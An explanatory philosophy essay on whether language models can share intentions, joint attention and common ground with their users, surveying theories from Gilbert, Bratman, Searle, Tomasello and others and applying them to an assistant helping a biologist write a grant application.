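# Do language models have shared intentionality with their users, and what would count as evidence for it?

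## What is shared intentionality, and why ask whether a chatbot has it?

Shared intentionality is the capacity to have goals, attention and knowledge jointly with someone else, with each party aware of having them jointly. Philosophers and psychologists use the term to explain what people do when they cook a meal together, carry a table together or hold a conversation. Many people now have long conversations with language models, so we can ask whether a person and a model can also have shared intentionality, and what observations would count as evidence of it.

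Shared intentionality is usually illustrated with a walk. To an onlooker, two strangers who happen to walk side by side along a road may look exactly like two friends out for a walk together. The difference shows when one of the pair turns off in another direction. A stranger won't react, but an abandoned friend will probably show surprise or protest, as Colle, Pellecchia and colleagues (2017) write in retelling the example in *Levels of Social Sharing and Clinical Implications for Severe Social Withdrawal*.

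The example comes from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who built it up in stages in *Walking Together* (1990). Sue is walking alone when a man, Jack, starts walking about a foot away from her. Being close is not enough to make this a walk together. Suppose each also wants to go on walking beside the other. Neither may know what the other wants, because Sue looks worried, so Jack suspects she would rather be alone, and Jack has a reputation as a recluse. Gilbert argues that something is still missing even if both wishes are completely in the open. If Jack drifts ahead, he is acting foolishly given what he wants, but Sue has no standing to tell him off. Two people out for a walk together do have that standing, and both of them know it. A short exchange is probably enough to give them that standing, such as Jack asking whether he may join her and Sue saying that would be nice.

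Philosophers disagree about whether a right to complain is part of acting together, but more of them agree that movements alone don't determine whether people are doing so. John Searle gave the example of people scattered about a park who all run to a shelter in the middle. In one version they run because it has started to rain, and in the other they are dancers and the run is part of the piece. Searle thought the difference was an internal one, in what each participant intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* cautions that some philosophers would find it premature to assume an internal difference, because they understand intention through the action itself and not as a psychological state behind it. The disagreement carries over to language models, whose side of a transcript could match a human collaborator's word for word. If the difference is internal, the transcript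 would not settle whether the model shares an intention with its user. But if it lies in how the parties respond when one of them departs from the plan, a long enough record of their dealings might show it.

### Intentionality, intention and what two parties can share

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, or to represent them. A belief that it is raining is about the rain, and so is a hope that the rain will stop. An intention, which is easy to confuse with intentionality, is a state of being settled on doing something, and it guides later planning and action. Someone who intends to catch the early train stops debating whether to go, sets an alarm and turns down a late dinner. Intentions are one kind of mental state that has intentionality, since they are about the thing to be done, but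 beliefs, hopes and fears have it too.

Sentences and pictures also have intentionality when someone uses them to convey what she has in mind. A printed weather forecast is about tomorrow's rain, but nobody thinks the paper has thoughts. Philosophers therefore distinguish this borrowed kind from original intentionality, which a thing has in its own right. *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ties original intentionality so closely to having a mind that it would be natural to say a computer with the first also had the second. The entry leaves room for doubt about this link, since some philosophers hope to ground aboutness in causal patterns that are not themselves mental. The aboutness of a language model's sentences is weak evidence that the model has original intentionality, because readers could be supplying that aboutness. Even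 a model with its own states about the world might not intend to do anything.

A shared intention is whatever makes it true that *we*, and not just you and I separately, intend to do something. The main theories disagree about what that is. For Michael Bratman, it is individual plans that fit together; for Gilbert, it is a commitment the parties make jointly; and for Searle, it is a special kind of intention in each participant. Shared intentionality is broader and includes shared attention and knowledge as well as shared goals.

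Joint attention is two parties attending to the same thing, each aware that the other is doing so. The standard example is two people at a table looking at and discussing an object between them. According to the summary on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, each one's attention depends to some degree on the other's, and many authors add that joint attention must be "wholly overt", with both parties fully aware that they are attending together. Lean accounts drop that last requirement. Siposova and Carpenter (2019), in *A new look at joint attention and common knowledge*, found little agreement on what joint attention is after more than forty years of research, and proposed that the term covers a cluster of different skills. Anyone who claims that a model has or lacks joint attention therefore has to say which of those skills they mean.

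Common ground is what people in a conversation jointly take for granted and rely on in what they say next. Two people can have the same information without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had sent one message to both, Fred could have asked Barney where they should all have lunch without first explaining that she was coming.

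Common knowledge is the strict version of this. It is something each party knows, knows the other knows, and so on without end. This quickly becomes implausible as a description of what goes on in anyone's head. In *Common Ground*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025) calculates that two people who wanted to verify only the first four layers would have to check 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 separate propositions, and a tour guide with nine tourists more than 11,000. He finds a more plausible model in the philosopher David Lewis, who replaced the endless list with a public basis. If two friends agree aloud to meet at the British Museum at noon, the agreement is the basis. Each has the information that it took place, and it indicates to each of them both that the other has that information and that they expect to meet at noon. From those facts, either friend can derive as many further layers as they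 need.

Knowledge is also too demanding because people can only know what is true, while common ground may contain mistakes. Two friends can have a conversation on the shared assumption that Napoleon was Greek. Most writers on conversation therefore define common ground in terms of belief or of acceptance, which means treating something as true for the purpose at hand.

### Where the idea comes from

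Philosophers of action took up the topic in earnest at the end of the 1980s. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller published an analysis of "we-intentions" in 1988. Gilbert's book *On Social Facts* followed in 1989, Searle's paper with the park example in 1990, and Bratman's on shared cooperative activity in 1992. Some of the thinking is much older, and Gilbert noted that her language closely resembled that of Hobbes and Rousseau on the joining of many wills into one. These writers mostly asked the conceptual question of what it takes for two or more people to act together.

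In the early 2000s the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who studies young children and great apes, turned the concept into a hypothesis about evolution. Apes understand a fair amount about what others want and see, but he hypothesized that they lack the ability and motivation to take on goals jointly. In *Shared Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) traces this difference to a point in evolution when individuals came to depend on one another for survival, and he credits the difference with producing humans' particular forms of cooperation and culture.

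He divides the capacity into joint and collective intentionality. Joint intentionality holds between partners who collaborate. Each has the goal that they act together, and this is common ground between them. They play different roles and attend jointly to whatever is relevant to the goal, while each keeps their own perspective. Collective intentionality holds within a cultural group. Its members may never have met, but they can coordinate because they follow the same conventions, belong to the same institutions and hold each other to the same norms. Full membership requires both conforming and correcting those who don't.

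Other researchers dispute the claim about apes. They report comparative studies suggesting that chimpanzees and orangutans may also attend jointly, make joint commitments and maintain conventions. Tomasello replies that if apes do all this, it is unclear why they have not produced anything like human cultural artifacts and practices. The reply has some force, but apes could lack human-like culture for some other reason.

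Language models don't fit neatly into this scheme. In Tomasello's account, small-scale collaboration comes first, and the conventions of a whole culture, including language, grow out of it. Developers train a model on the written output of such cultures, so it can reproduce many conventions, including the phrases people use when they collaborate, although it has never collaborated with anyone the way a child does. Its fluency with these conventions is therefore weak evidence that it is capable of two-party sharing, the kind at issue between a user and a model.

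### How a chat assistant works

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. Other software selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict a huge amount of text, mostly written by humans. In a second stage, called post-training, they train it further using example dialogues, ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable results. This produces an assistant, which is a language model trained and deployed to take one side of a conversation with a user.

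The user sees an exchange of messages, but the model processes a single document in which labels mark who contributed what. It performs the same computation on the user's words as on the assistant's earlier ones, and only the labels and the patterns associated with them in training distinguish the two. The software supplies the conversation so far with each new message, and different machines may handle the next turn. It is therefore not obvious who the other party to the conversation would be. Candidates include the trained model, the particular run that produced this conversation, and the assistant character in the document.

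The model can only process a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation exceeds that limit, the software may drop or summarise the earliest parts, and the user may not notice. The document also often contains text that the user never sees. The company that runs the service usually places a system prompt at the top, with instructions about tone, permitted topics or the product it wants to promote. Many services also store notes about the user and insert some of them into later conversations, though the model itself generally does not change after training. This matters for common ground because the user and the model may be working from different records of their exchanges.

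Assistants also act. The model writes a command to search the web, edit a file or run a program, for example, and the surrounding software executes it and adds the result to the document. By repeating this loop, an assistant can work on a task for hours with only occasional corrections from the user. Such a project has stages, a division of labour and plans that can conflict, so it is a better test of acting together than a single question and answer.

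### What turns on the answer

Whether a chatbot has shared intentionality affects how to interpret its use of "we". An assistant helping with a grant application may write "we should cut the second aim". This could be a polite instruction, a habit of phrasing picked up from human writing, or a report of something the two parties are doing jointly. "Together" is also ambiguous. Gilbert imagines a spymaster who says that Kim and Don will be travelling together on Friday, meaning only that they will be on the same train, when Kim has no idea that Don will be there. She argues that "we" in the full sense has practical consequences. If Sue accepts that *we* are trying to walk side by side and sees Jack pulling ahead, she has a reason to speak up, without any further premise about what she personally wants. This raises the question of whether an assistant's "we" has similar consequences for what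 it does next.

A more practical reason to ask concerns reliance. There are two senses in which a user may be entitled to expect an assistant to point out an error. Experience with the system may make a warning likely, or the assistant may owe the user a warning, as a partner would, so that the user can legitimately complain if none comes. Gilbert draws this distinction for Jack and Sue, and it matters at least as much here. Someone who takes an assistant for a partner may stop checking its work, wrongly believing it is obliged to warn them, when only its track record could justify that trust.

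The question also bears on whether people should treat the assistant as a colleague, a tool or something else. Clark thinks users already answer this in practice by acting on the pretence that an artificial agent is a real one of a nonstandard type, and trying to establish whatever common ground fits the pretence. This seems right for a talking satnav, but less clearly right for someone who has spent weeks on a project with an assistant and sincerely regards the work as joint. Clark's account also describes only how people behave towards these systems, so it leaves open whether the relation they act out is ever real.

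Whether a language model is conscious is a separate question, since the two strangers on the road are both conscious but share no intention. Theories disagree about whether a party without consciousness could share one. Searle held that a state has intentionality only if it could in principle become conscious, in which case an unconscious machine would have nothing to share. Philosophers who explain intentionality through causal patterns need not accept that condition. Consciousness may also matter to the requirement that each party be aware of what is joint, because "aware" can mean having a conscious experience or only having information available to guide what one does next.

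## What do philosophers require of two parties who act together?

Suppose a biologist has two weeks to apply for a grant to study soil fungi, and she writes the application with an AI assistant. The application needs a description of the project's three aims, a budget and a summary for non-specialists. She supplies the ideas and her earlier results. The assistant drafts most of the text and checks the budget against the funder's rules, and each revises what the other has written. Philosophers have proposed several sets of conditions for calling something like this a joint activity. Whether any assistant meets them is a separate question, which depends partly on whether a language model has intentions at all.

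Two parties can coordinate well without acting together. In *Three strategies for shared intention*, Butterfill (2025) imagines two unsociable people who wash dishes in a cramped kitchen and work around each other smoothly.

### An intention that begins with "we"

In the 1990 paper that contains his park example, Searle argued that people can all intend the same outcome, and know this about one another, without acting together. He imagined business school graduates who have all learned that they will help humanity most by pursuing their own interests. Each intends to help humanity in that way and knows that the others intend the same. Searle thought it clear that they are not helping humanity together. He then changed one detail, so that on graduation day the graduates make a pact to help humanity, each by pursuing their own interests. They may behave exactly as before, but now they are carrying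 out a collective intention.

Searle concluded that individual intentions do not add up to a collective one, even together with beliefs about what other people intend. Each participant must have an intention of the form "we intend", which can't be reduced to "I intend" plus something else. Each person's individual intention derives from this collective one. In the grant case, the user would intend that *we* write the application through her explaining the aims, and the assistant would intend that *we* write it through its drafting them. Butterfill reads this "we-intention" as a new kind of attitude, in the sense in which desires and intentions are different kinds.

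Searle insisted that all intentions, including we-intentions, are in individual heads and not in a group mind. Even a brain in a vat, he argued, kept alive and fed false experiences, could have a we-intention. Someone who hallucinated a partner would be badly mistaken about what he was doing but would still have the intention.

Critics object that Searle's account leaves out how the parties are related. A user might sincerely think "we are writing this" when the assistant has no corresponding intention. Searle can reply that the user would then have a we-intention but no joint action, which requires another participant with a we-intention. But two people could have matching we-intentions by coincidence, without either adjusting to what the other does. Searle ties the collective intention to the individual one within a single mind, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out,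 he does not explore how to extend that structure to several people.

### Individual plans that fit together

Bratman tries to supply the missing relation using only ordinary intentions. He starts with how plans organise one person's life. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* gives the example of a plan to visit his sister in Boston, which he can adopt before deciding how to get from the airport to her house. Anyone with a plan is under rational pressure to find the means to carry it out, to keep it consistent with their other plans and not to reopen it without new information. Bratman argues that if each person's plan concerns what both of them will do, the same pressures will lead them to coordinate and to help each other when needed.

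He developed the theory over three decades. His 1992 paper on shared cooperative activity began from three features, which Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. In 1993 Bratman gave conditions for shared intention itself. You and I intend to do something if each of us intends that we do it, if each intends that we do it in accordance with and because of both intentions and their meshing subplans, and if all this is common knowledge between us. Subplans mesh when the parties can carry them all out together. His 2014 book added that each person's intention must depend on the other's continuing. The later lecture on the Boston trip contains five conditions:

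1. Each party intends that they do the thing. The user and the assistant would each have to intend that they write the application, and not just that each write a section.
2. Each intends that they do it partly by way of the other's intention. This excludes a kidnapper who intends that "we" travel to Boston with you in the boot of his car. It would also exclude a user who planned to extract the text by a trick that bypassed whatever the assistant intended.
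3. Each intends that they do it by way of subplans that mesh, and by responding to each other in ways that keep the joint activity on track. If the user had been planning on two salaries and the assistant had budgeted for one, each would intend to settle the difference and not simply to overwrite the other's figures.
4. Each party's intention will persist, other things equal, if and only if the other's does.
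5. These facts are largely out in the open, in that each party can learn them from evidence.

The parties must also respond to each other as they act. Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, explains that this requirement excludes "prepackaged" cases, in which people plan something together and then carry it out in parallel. A user and an assistant who agreed on an outline on the first day and never looked at each other's sections again would be such a case. Bratman requires the parties to intend that their subplans mesh, but the subplans need not mesh from the start. Two authors who still disagree about the budget can therefore already share an intention to write the application.

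I don't normally control what you do, so it may seem odd that I could intend that we do something. Bratman's answer is that each person's intention depends on the other's. If I know that you will carry on as long as I do, I can be reasonably confident that my continuing settles whether we succeed, and you can be equally confident about yours. Two travellers' intentions may depend on each other because the trip would be no fun alone, because each needs the other's help to board the plane, or because they have exchanged promises. The parties can also have quite different reasons for taking part.

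Bratman can also use these conditions to answer the business-school case. The graduates in Searle's first version don't intend to help humanity by way of one another's intentions, and if one became a monk, the others would have no reason to change their plans. They lack the connections Bratman's theory requires, so the case doesn't show that individual intentions could never be enough.

The standard objection to Bratman is that his account is circular. He explains acting together by saying that each party intends that they act together, which seems to presuppose what he is explaining. He replies that "together" in the first condition has a neutral sense, in which two strangers on the same flight are travelling to Boston together, and that the other conditions make the activity cooperative. This works well for the grant application, because two people could both contribute text to one document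 without cooperating, for instance by repeatedly undoing each other's changes. It is harder to find a neutral description of activities such as getting married, where cooperation seems to be part of the activity itself.

Butterfill observes that after three decades nobody has published a generally accepted counterexample to Bratman's theory. That is impressive, but Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient for shared intention. Cases of acting together that don't meet them are therefore not counterexamples, and a party who doesn't meet them might still share an intention in some other way.

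### A commitment that neither party can cancel alone

Salice and Henriksen (2021), in *Disturbances of Shared Intentionality in Schizophrenia and Autism*, describe a case close to the grant application. Two people each intend to write a paper, learn of each other's intention, and decide to write it together, partly because each knows the other wants to. They then agree who will write which part. On this account, which draws heavily on Bratman, either person can end the shared intention by changing their mind when they find something more appealing to do.

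Gilbert argues that people who act together normally owe each other their contributions and are at fault if they leave without the others' agreement. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), she describes José and Marta walking to the bank. If José stops halfway, Marta has the standing to demand that he carry on, just as people who have agreed to walk together do. If he announces that he is going home, she may feel that he should have got her agreement first. People can arrange things differently, as when two acquaintances walk together only as long as it suits them both. Someone who becomes unable to continue can also usually just say so.

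She explains this by a joint commitment. Two people have a collective goal when they are jointly committed to endorse that goal "as a body", which means roughly that their combined actions should resemble those of a single agent who had it. They act together if and only if each acts in light of this commitment in order to help fulfil it. In the basic case, they create the commitment by openly expressing that they are ready for it, and these expressions are common knowledge between them. Neither can then cancel it alone. Each has standing to demand that the other conform because, as a co-author of the commitment, each is demanding something that is in a sense their own.

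In the grant case, "Shall we write this together?" and "Yes, let's start with the aims" would probably be enough to commit the user and the assistant jointly, if both remarks really expressed readiness to be committed. If the assistant then left the budget half finished, the user could demand the rest. The assistant would also need the standing to rebuke a user who quietly dropped the application. This is a demanding requirement for asymmetric joint action, in which the parties differ greatly in what they contribute and in what can be asked of them.

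Bratman doubts that shared intention always brings obligations. He imagines string players who have been reading Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised self-interest, and who insist that they owe one another nothing. They could still intend to play the quartet by way of meshing plans, and respond to one another superbly. He also asks what obligations there could be if one party has coerced or deceived the other, or if they are doing something monstrous. Gilbert replies to the last point that the obligations she has in mind are not moral. Partners in a crime have standing to make demands of each other, though they ought not to make or comply with them.

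Gilbert also raises her own objection to Bratman in *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*. She imagines a customer who wants human-like creatures that can carry a heavy table up the steps to her house. Creatures built to Bratman's design have ordinary intentions, which they can drop at will, so one might be drawn to something else and walk off halfway up. Creatures that understand joint commitments know that they cannot release themselves from one. Gilbert has shown that obligations would make the arrangement more stable, but not that Bratman's creatures were never carrying the table together. Bratman can add that mutual need or enjoyment often holds people to a plan as well as an obligation would.

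The two theories differ most sharply over what each party must want. Suppose Marta and José have agreed to walk to the bank, but Marta privately plans to start a quarrel halfway and José plans to complain about his knee. According to Gilbert, getting to the bank is still their collective goal, although neither has it as a personal goal. Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, finds such cases somewhat persuasive but rejects her conclusion. He thinks that when both parties have lost their resolve, mainly a binding commitment remains, which is different from an intention. Kopec and Miller (2018), in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, go further and offer counterexamples to Gilbert's view as a whole. Roelofs seems right about explaining behaviour, since the pair's private plans explain why they will probably never reach the bank, whereas the agreement mainly explains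 why each could complain if they don't. But the commitment is a better guide to what the parties owe each other.

Psychologists and philosophers have tested how ordinary people think about acting together, with mixed results. Butterfill reports that Gomez-Lavin and Rachar interpreted their 2019 findings as evidence that everyday thinking contains distinctive features of Gilbert's account. Löhr challenged that interpretation on methodological grounds. In *Intuitions about Joint Commitment* (2022), Michael and Butterfill gave untrained participants controlled scenarios and obtained findings that appear to support the opposite conclusion.

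### Asking what we should do

Two people who are willing to cooperate may still struggle to decide what to do, because each person's right choice depends on the other's. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* (Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan, 2022) gives the example of someone who hands you a copy of her new book. She may be giving it to you or only showing it to you, and either mistake would be embarrassing. You try to work out what she intends, but what she can sensibly intend depends on how she expects you to take it, which depends on what you think she intends.

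The same thing could happen with the grant application. The user pastes in a paragraph from an old proposal without comment. She may want it in the new text or mean it only as background. If each party tries to predict the other, the predictions never end. Stopping after two or three rounds doesn't help, since each party would still need to know what the other expects. It also doesn't help that either reading would work if both parties adopted it, because that gives them no reason to choose one over the other.

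Theories of team reasoning, also called we-reasoning, avoid the regress by having each party ask "what should *we* do?" instead of "what should I do, given what you will do?". Each party works out the best combination of actions for the pair, then performs their own part in it. Some of these theorists count the resulting intentions as a shared intention. The group's aims can differ from those of its members. In an example that Butterfill takes from the economist Robert Sugden, every member of a group might prefer wine bars to pubs while the group acts on an objective that ranks pubs higher. Salice and Henriksen add that to reason this way, a person must first see herself as a member of the group and be able to think "I am one of us".

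A critic can ask where the group's preferences come from if there is no group mind. One proposal is that the group aims at the greatest total benefit to its members, but Chater and colleagues think this gives the wrong answer when power is unequal. If a gangster's poor and frightened sidekick hands him a stolen watch, the gangster will keep it. If the gangster hands it to the sidekick, the sidekick will look at it and give it back. Both understand this, even though the total benefit might be greater if the poorer man had the watch.

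Their own answer is virtual bargaining, in which each party works out what the two *would* agree to if they could negotiate, and then does their part in it. They imagine two business rivals choosing seats at a seaside restaurant where only one chair has a full view. One rival lives far inland and hasn't seen the sea for years. If this is common ground, both can infer that the inland rival would win a negotiation for that chair. If each has only learned it by privately researching the other, the inland rival would cause offence by heading straight for the chair. Suppose the application is a page too long and the user has said reviewers care most about whether a project is feasible. An assistant reasoning this way could, without asking, cut the history of the field and leave the timetable alone.

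Virtual bargaining explains how parties can arrive at one interpretation without discussing it, provided they already have enough common ground. It is less useful for explaining whether they are bound by that interpretation afterwards. Chater and colleagues use "shared intentionality" broadly, for any case in which people reach a commonly agreed interpretation, understanding, decision or plan. Two parties could therefore satisfy their account by agreeing on how to interpret a pasted paragraph, without sharing an intention in Bratman's sense to write the whole application.

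### Joint action for simpler agents

Young children play and build things with other people before they seem able to form intentions about other people's intentions, so Bratman's conditions seem too demanding. Bratman replies that the complicated contents can be implicit. Someone may consciously intend only "that we do this", while the rest consists in being disposed to keep track of the partner and to be annoyed with oneself for letting the partner down. He also replies that the conditions are only sufficient, so other agents might share an intention through a different psychological mechanism.

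The replies protect Bratman's theory as an account of adults, but they leave open what the other mechanisms are. Asarnow points out that Bratman's intentions belong to agents who plan, and that small children and many animals plausibly do not plan in this sense but act on beliefs and desires over short periods. He describes a series of imaginary agents with gradually richer minds and argues that some agents without plans can share agency just as fully as Bratman's can. These agents need, among other things, a taste for doing things with others and some grasp of what others think and want, but they cannot extend a joint activity over time. On this view, an agent without plans might share in rewriting a paragraph but not in working on an application for two weeks.

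Butterfill and Pacherie (2020), in *Towards a Blueprint for a Social Animal*, start by assuming even less about the two parties. They borrow loosely from research on infants and animals to describe a creature called Alphonso, who can recognise the goals of others' actions but knows nothing of intentions or other mental states. Alphonso finds one of his kin pushing a boulder that blocks their path, and joins in. They gradually fall into a rhythm and rock the boulder harder until it gives way. Neither planned this. Seeing a boulder that two can push prompts them to push it, and their movements synchronise automatically. Butterfill and Pacherie call moving the boulder a joint goal, meaning an outcome to which the actions are directed *collectively*, not just individually. The pushes count as collectively directed because they are coordinated in a way that makes the outcome more likely.

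These creatures can also manage without common knowledge. When failure would do little harm, Alphonso begins one part of a task as if help were coming, which makes his goal more noticeable to others and help more likely. Hunting a large pig is too dangerous for that, so he joins in only if the pig is so loud that everyone nearby must have noticed it, or if he can see that one of his kin has both him and the pig in view. These rules of thumb pick out many of the situations in which more sophisticated agents would have common knowledge. They fail when two equally noticeable pigs turn up, because the hunters have no way to settle which one to attack.

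A user and an assistant would meet the minimal conditions if their revisions were coordinated in a way that made a finished application more likely, even if neither thought of the goal as shared. These conditions are easy to satisfy, and someone might fairly object that Butterfill and Pacherie have changed the subject, since they count any event made up of two agents' actions and a common effect as a joint action in the broadest sense. They describe some of their cases as possible *prototypes* of joint action, and they aim to find out how much cooperation a few simple abilities can produce. That is a good reason to study Alphonso, but meeting his conditions would tell us little about whether two parties are partners in Gilbert's sense.

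### Must one theory be right?

Butterfill argues that different theories fit different phenomena, though philosophers usually treat these theories as rivals. He distinguishes three strategies. Reductive theories, such as Bratman's, explain shared intention in terms of the ordinary attitudes of individuals. Plural-subject theories hold that one intention can belong to two people at once, just as siblings share a parent. Aggregate theories hold that the individuals make up a further agent with intentions of its own, much as smaller animals make up a Portuguese man o'war. Team reasoning is one way to construct such an agent.

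He argues that people can put a theory of acting together into practice. Two housemates with dishes to wash might have read Bratman and decide to form the intentions he lists and make them explicit to each other. Another pair might think of themselves as jointly having a single intention to wash up, and hold themselves to what follows from it. A third might work out what their household, as one agent, would prefer. With practice, each pair could do this without thinking about it. All three pairs would be washing the dishes together, and we would need to know the theory each was following to understand how they saw what they were doing.

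Opponents could deny that every recipe produces genuine shared intention, but Butterfill thinks they would then need a way to identify shared intention independently of any theory, and philosophers mostly point to examples such as washing up. His argument is weaker as evidence about what people really are, because a couple who regard themselves as one subject may only be behaving as if they were. Butterfill claims only that it is reasonable to accept the theory as true of them unless something such as incoherence counts against it. He also worries that his conclusion seems to imply that anything goes. Still, he gives good reason not to conclude that two parties aren't acting together just because they fail to meet one theory's conditions.

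Living out a theory also requires a point of view. Butterfill contrasts people with bread dough, which has no perspective on the theories that bakers apply to it. Two housemates can adopt a recipe for sharing an intention, but one of them cannot adopt it on behalf of both. The main accounts differ on four conditions in particular:

| Theory | Intention | Common knowledge | Commitment | Responsiveness |
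|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman's planning theory | Each intends that they do it, by way of the other's intention and meshing subplans | Required, in that the conditions are largely out in the open | None to the other party; each must keep their own plans coherent and stable | Required, both in what each intends and in what each does |
| Gilbert's joint commitment | No personal intention to reach the goal; each acts in light of the joint commitment | Required when the parties express readiness | Required; neither can cancel it alone, and each has standing to demand and rebuke | Required indirectly, since the parties' actions must mesh to fulfil the commitment |
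| Searle's we-intention | An irreducible "we intend" in each head | Not required | Not required | Not required in order to have the intention |
| Team reasoning and virtual bargaining | Each intends their part in what "we" should do | Required, in that the reasoning starts from common ground | Not required | Not required if both reach the same answer independently |
| Butterfill and Pacherie's minimal account | Not required; the actions are collectively directed to an outcome | Not required; noticeable events and lines of sight stand in for it | Not required | Required as coordination, which can be automatic |

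## Does a language model have intentions that could be shared?

The main theories, apart from Butterfill and Pacherie's minimal account, require each party to intend something. The biologist intends to finish her grant application. If the assistant intends nothing, most of these theories imply that she is writing alone with an elaborate tool, however well the drafts fit together.

In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams contrasts believing that there is beer in the fridge with intending to put some there. The belief is supposed to match the world, while the intention is supposed to change it. Williams adds that many theories of language require an intention behind any assertion, question or recommendation. If those theories are right and the assistant has no intentions, its "we should cut the second aim" isn't a recommendation.

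### Reasons to think it intends nothing

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, rejects the common argument that talk of a model's intentions is superfluous because the model "just" predicts the next token. He replies that the same reasoning would make talk of human intentions superfluous too. Following the vision scientist David Marr, he points out that we can describe an information-processing system by its purpose, its procedure or its physical parts, and that these descriptions don't compete. A complete account of a person's neurons would not show that she had no plans, so a sceptic has to say what a model lacks that having intentions requires.

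In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested thinking of an assistant as playing a role. We can predict what a character in a play will do from her goals without supposing that anyone really has those goals. They offered this mainly as a safe way of talking and made no strong claim about whether the model itself has goals. Shevlin considers the stronger view that there is nothing behind the role, and objects that human role-play always has an actor behind it. A character sounds angry because the actor intends to portray anger. If a model has no mental states, it is unclear why predictions based on its goals work so well. One answer is that it stitches together patterns from human writing. Shevlin thinks this fits early models, which drifted from one voice to another, better than it fits assistants that keep to a task while taking in new information. He is right that something must organise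 this behaviour, but it could be very unlike an actor.

The role-play view is most convincing about what assistants say of themselves. Shevlin describes how the AI company Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a vending business in its offices. The model announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. He also notes that human writing is full of talk about inner states, so a model trained on it would produce such talk whether or not it had inner states. An assistant's statement that "I intend to check the budget next" is therefore weak evidence of an intention, and what the assistant then does with the budget is better evidence.

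Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros, in *Transforming Agency* (2024), set conditions for agency that a model's behaviour alone could not meet. They say an agent produces and maintains itself as an individual, initiates its interactions with its surroundings, and follows norms that arise from its own activity. The usual example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which is good for it because it would die without food. A language model doesn't maintain itself, and its aims come from developers and users. It also used to act only when someone sent it a message, though this is less true of assistants that work alone for hours. These seem to be good conditions for having interests of one's own, but they are less obviously conditions for intending. Bratman explains intentions by their role in planning, and a system could have states with that role even if nothing was good or bad for it.

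Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, cites research suggesting that humans' animal ancestors had a series of distinct and increasingly complex forms of agency, and that humans then began to share agency and coordinate it through language. If so, a model's fluency is weak evidence of either individual or shared agency. But these abilities may not have to develop in the order they evolved, and Tomasello presents the comparison as something AI researchers could learn from, which suggests he doesn't think the gap between artificial and natural agents is permanent.

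### Many beliefs and one desire

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) tries to be as generous to language models as he can and still reaches a largely negative conclusion. He distinguishes "deep" theories, which treat beliefs and desires as internal states that cause behaviour, from "shallow" ones, which treat them as dispositions to behave in appropriate ways. He adopts a shallow theory because models are more likely to count as having beliefs and desires under it. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour much better by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them.

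To test this, Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac got married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was that day, and where a fan of Balzac should go to see the town where he was married. The answers were consistent with one another, although on another trial the model said Balzac was married in Paris. Frankish argues that we could have predicted the consistent answers only by crediting the model with the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, and that the same goes for millions of other facts.

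Frankish is much less willing to attribute desires to a model. Dennett's method credits a system with the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People want to inform and advise each other because they are social and depend on cooperation, but informing people doesn't serve any need of a model's. Frankish therefore credits it with a single desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must produce replies that are cooperative by human standards. Similarly, we can credit a chess computer with wanting to play chess, though not for the thrill of competition.

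Frankish describes the chat game as a game for one player. If he is right, the biologist and the assistant can't share an intention to finish the application, because the assistant wants only to produce suitable replies and the biologist is only the source of its inputs.

Frankish argues that people aren't just playing the chat game too, because their words are part of a wider pattern of behaviour that we can't predict without assuming many more desires. This distinguished people from the chatbot he tested, but it works less well for current assistants. Suppose an assistant says it will check the budget, opens the funder's rules, finds that they cap travel costs and corrects the spreadsheet. We can better predict which file it will open next by assuming that it wants the budget to comply than by assuming that it wants to produce a cooperative reply. If Frankish replied that the assistant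 has no *need* of a compliant budget, his argument would depend on needs, whereas he adopted a shallow theory because it requires only that attributing a desire helps us predict behaviour.

### Intentions by interpretation and by degree

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids part of this dispute by describing the systems we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret it, from its behaviour, as having the belief, whether or not it really does. If we define quasi-intentions the same way, the assistant could have a quasi-intention to finish the application.

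In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that this standard is too easy to meet. Chalmers himself says that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", and that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has some. Congdon thinks that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would have them too. The objection is fair if we want to know whether the assistant is a partner, since two quasi-intentions that fit together might only make a quasi-shared intention. But with the concept of a quasi-intention, we can ask whether the assistant behaves as if it had an intention with the right content before we settle what a real intention is.

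In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models really have beliefs, desires and intentions. They look for two components of these states: internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that models meet key conditions from several theories of representation, but find the evidence about dispositions to act inconclusive.

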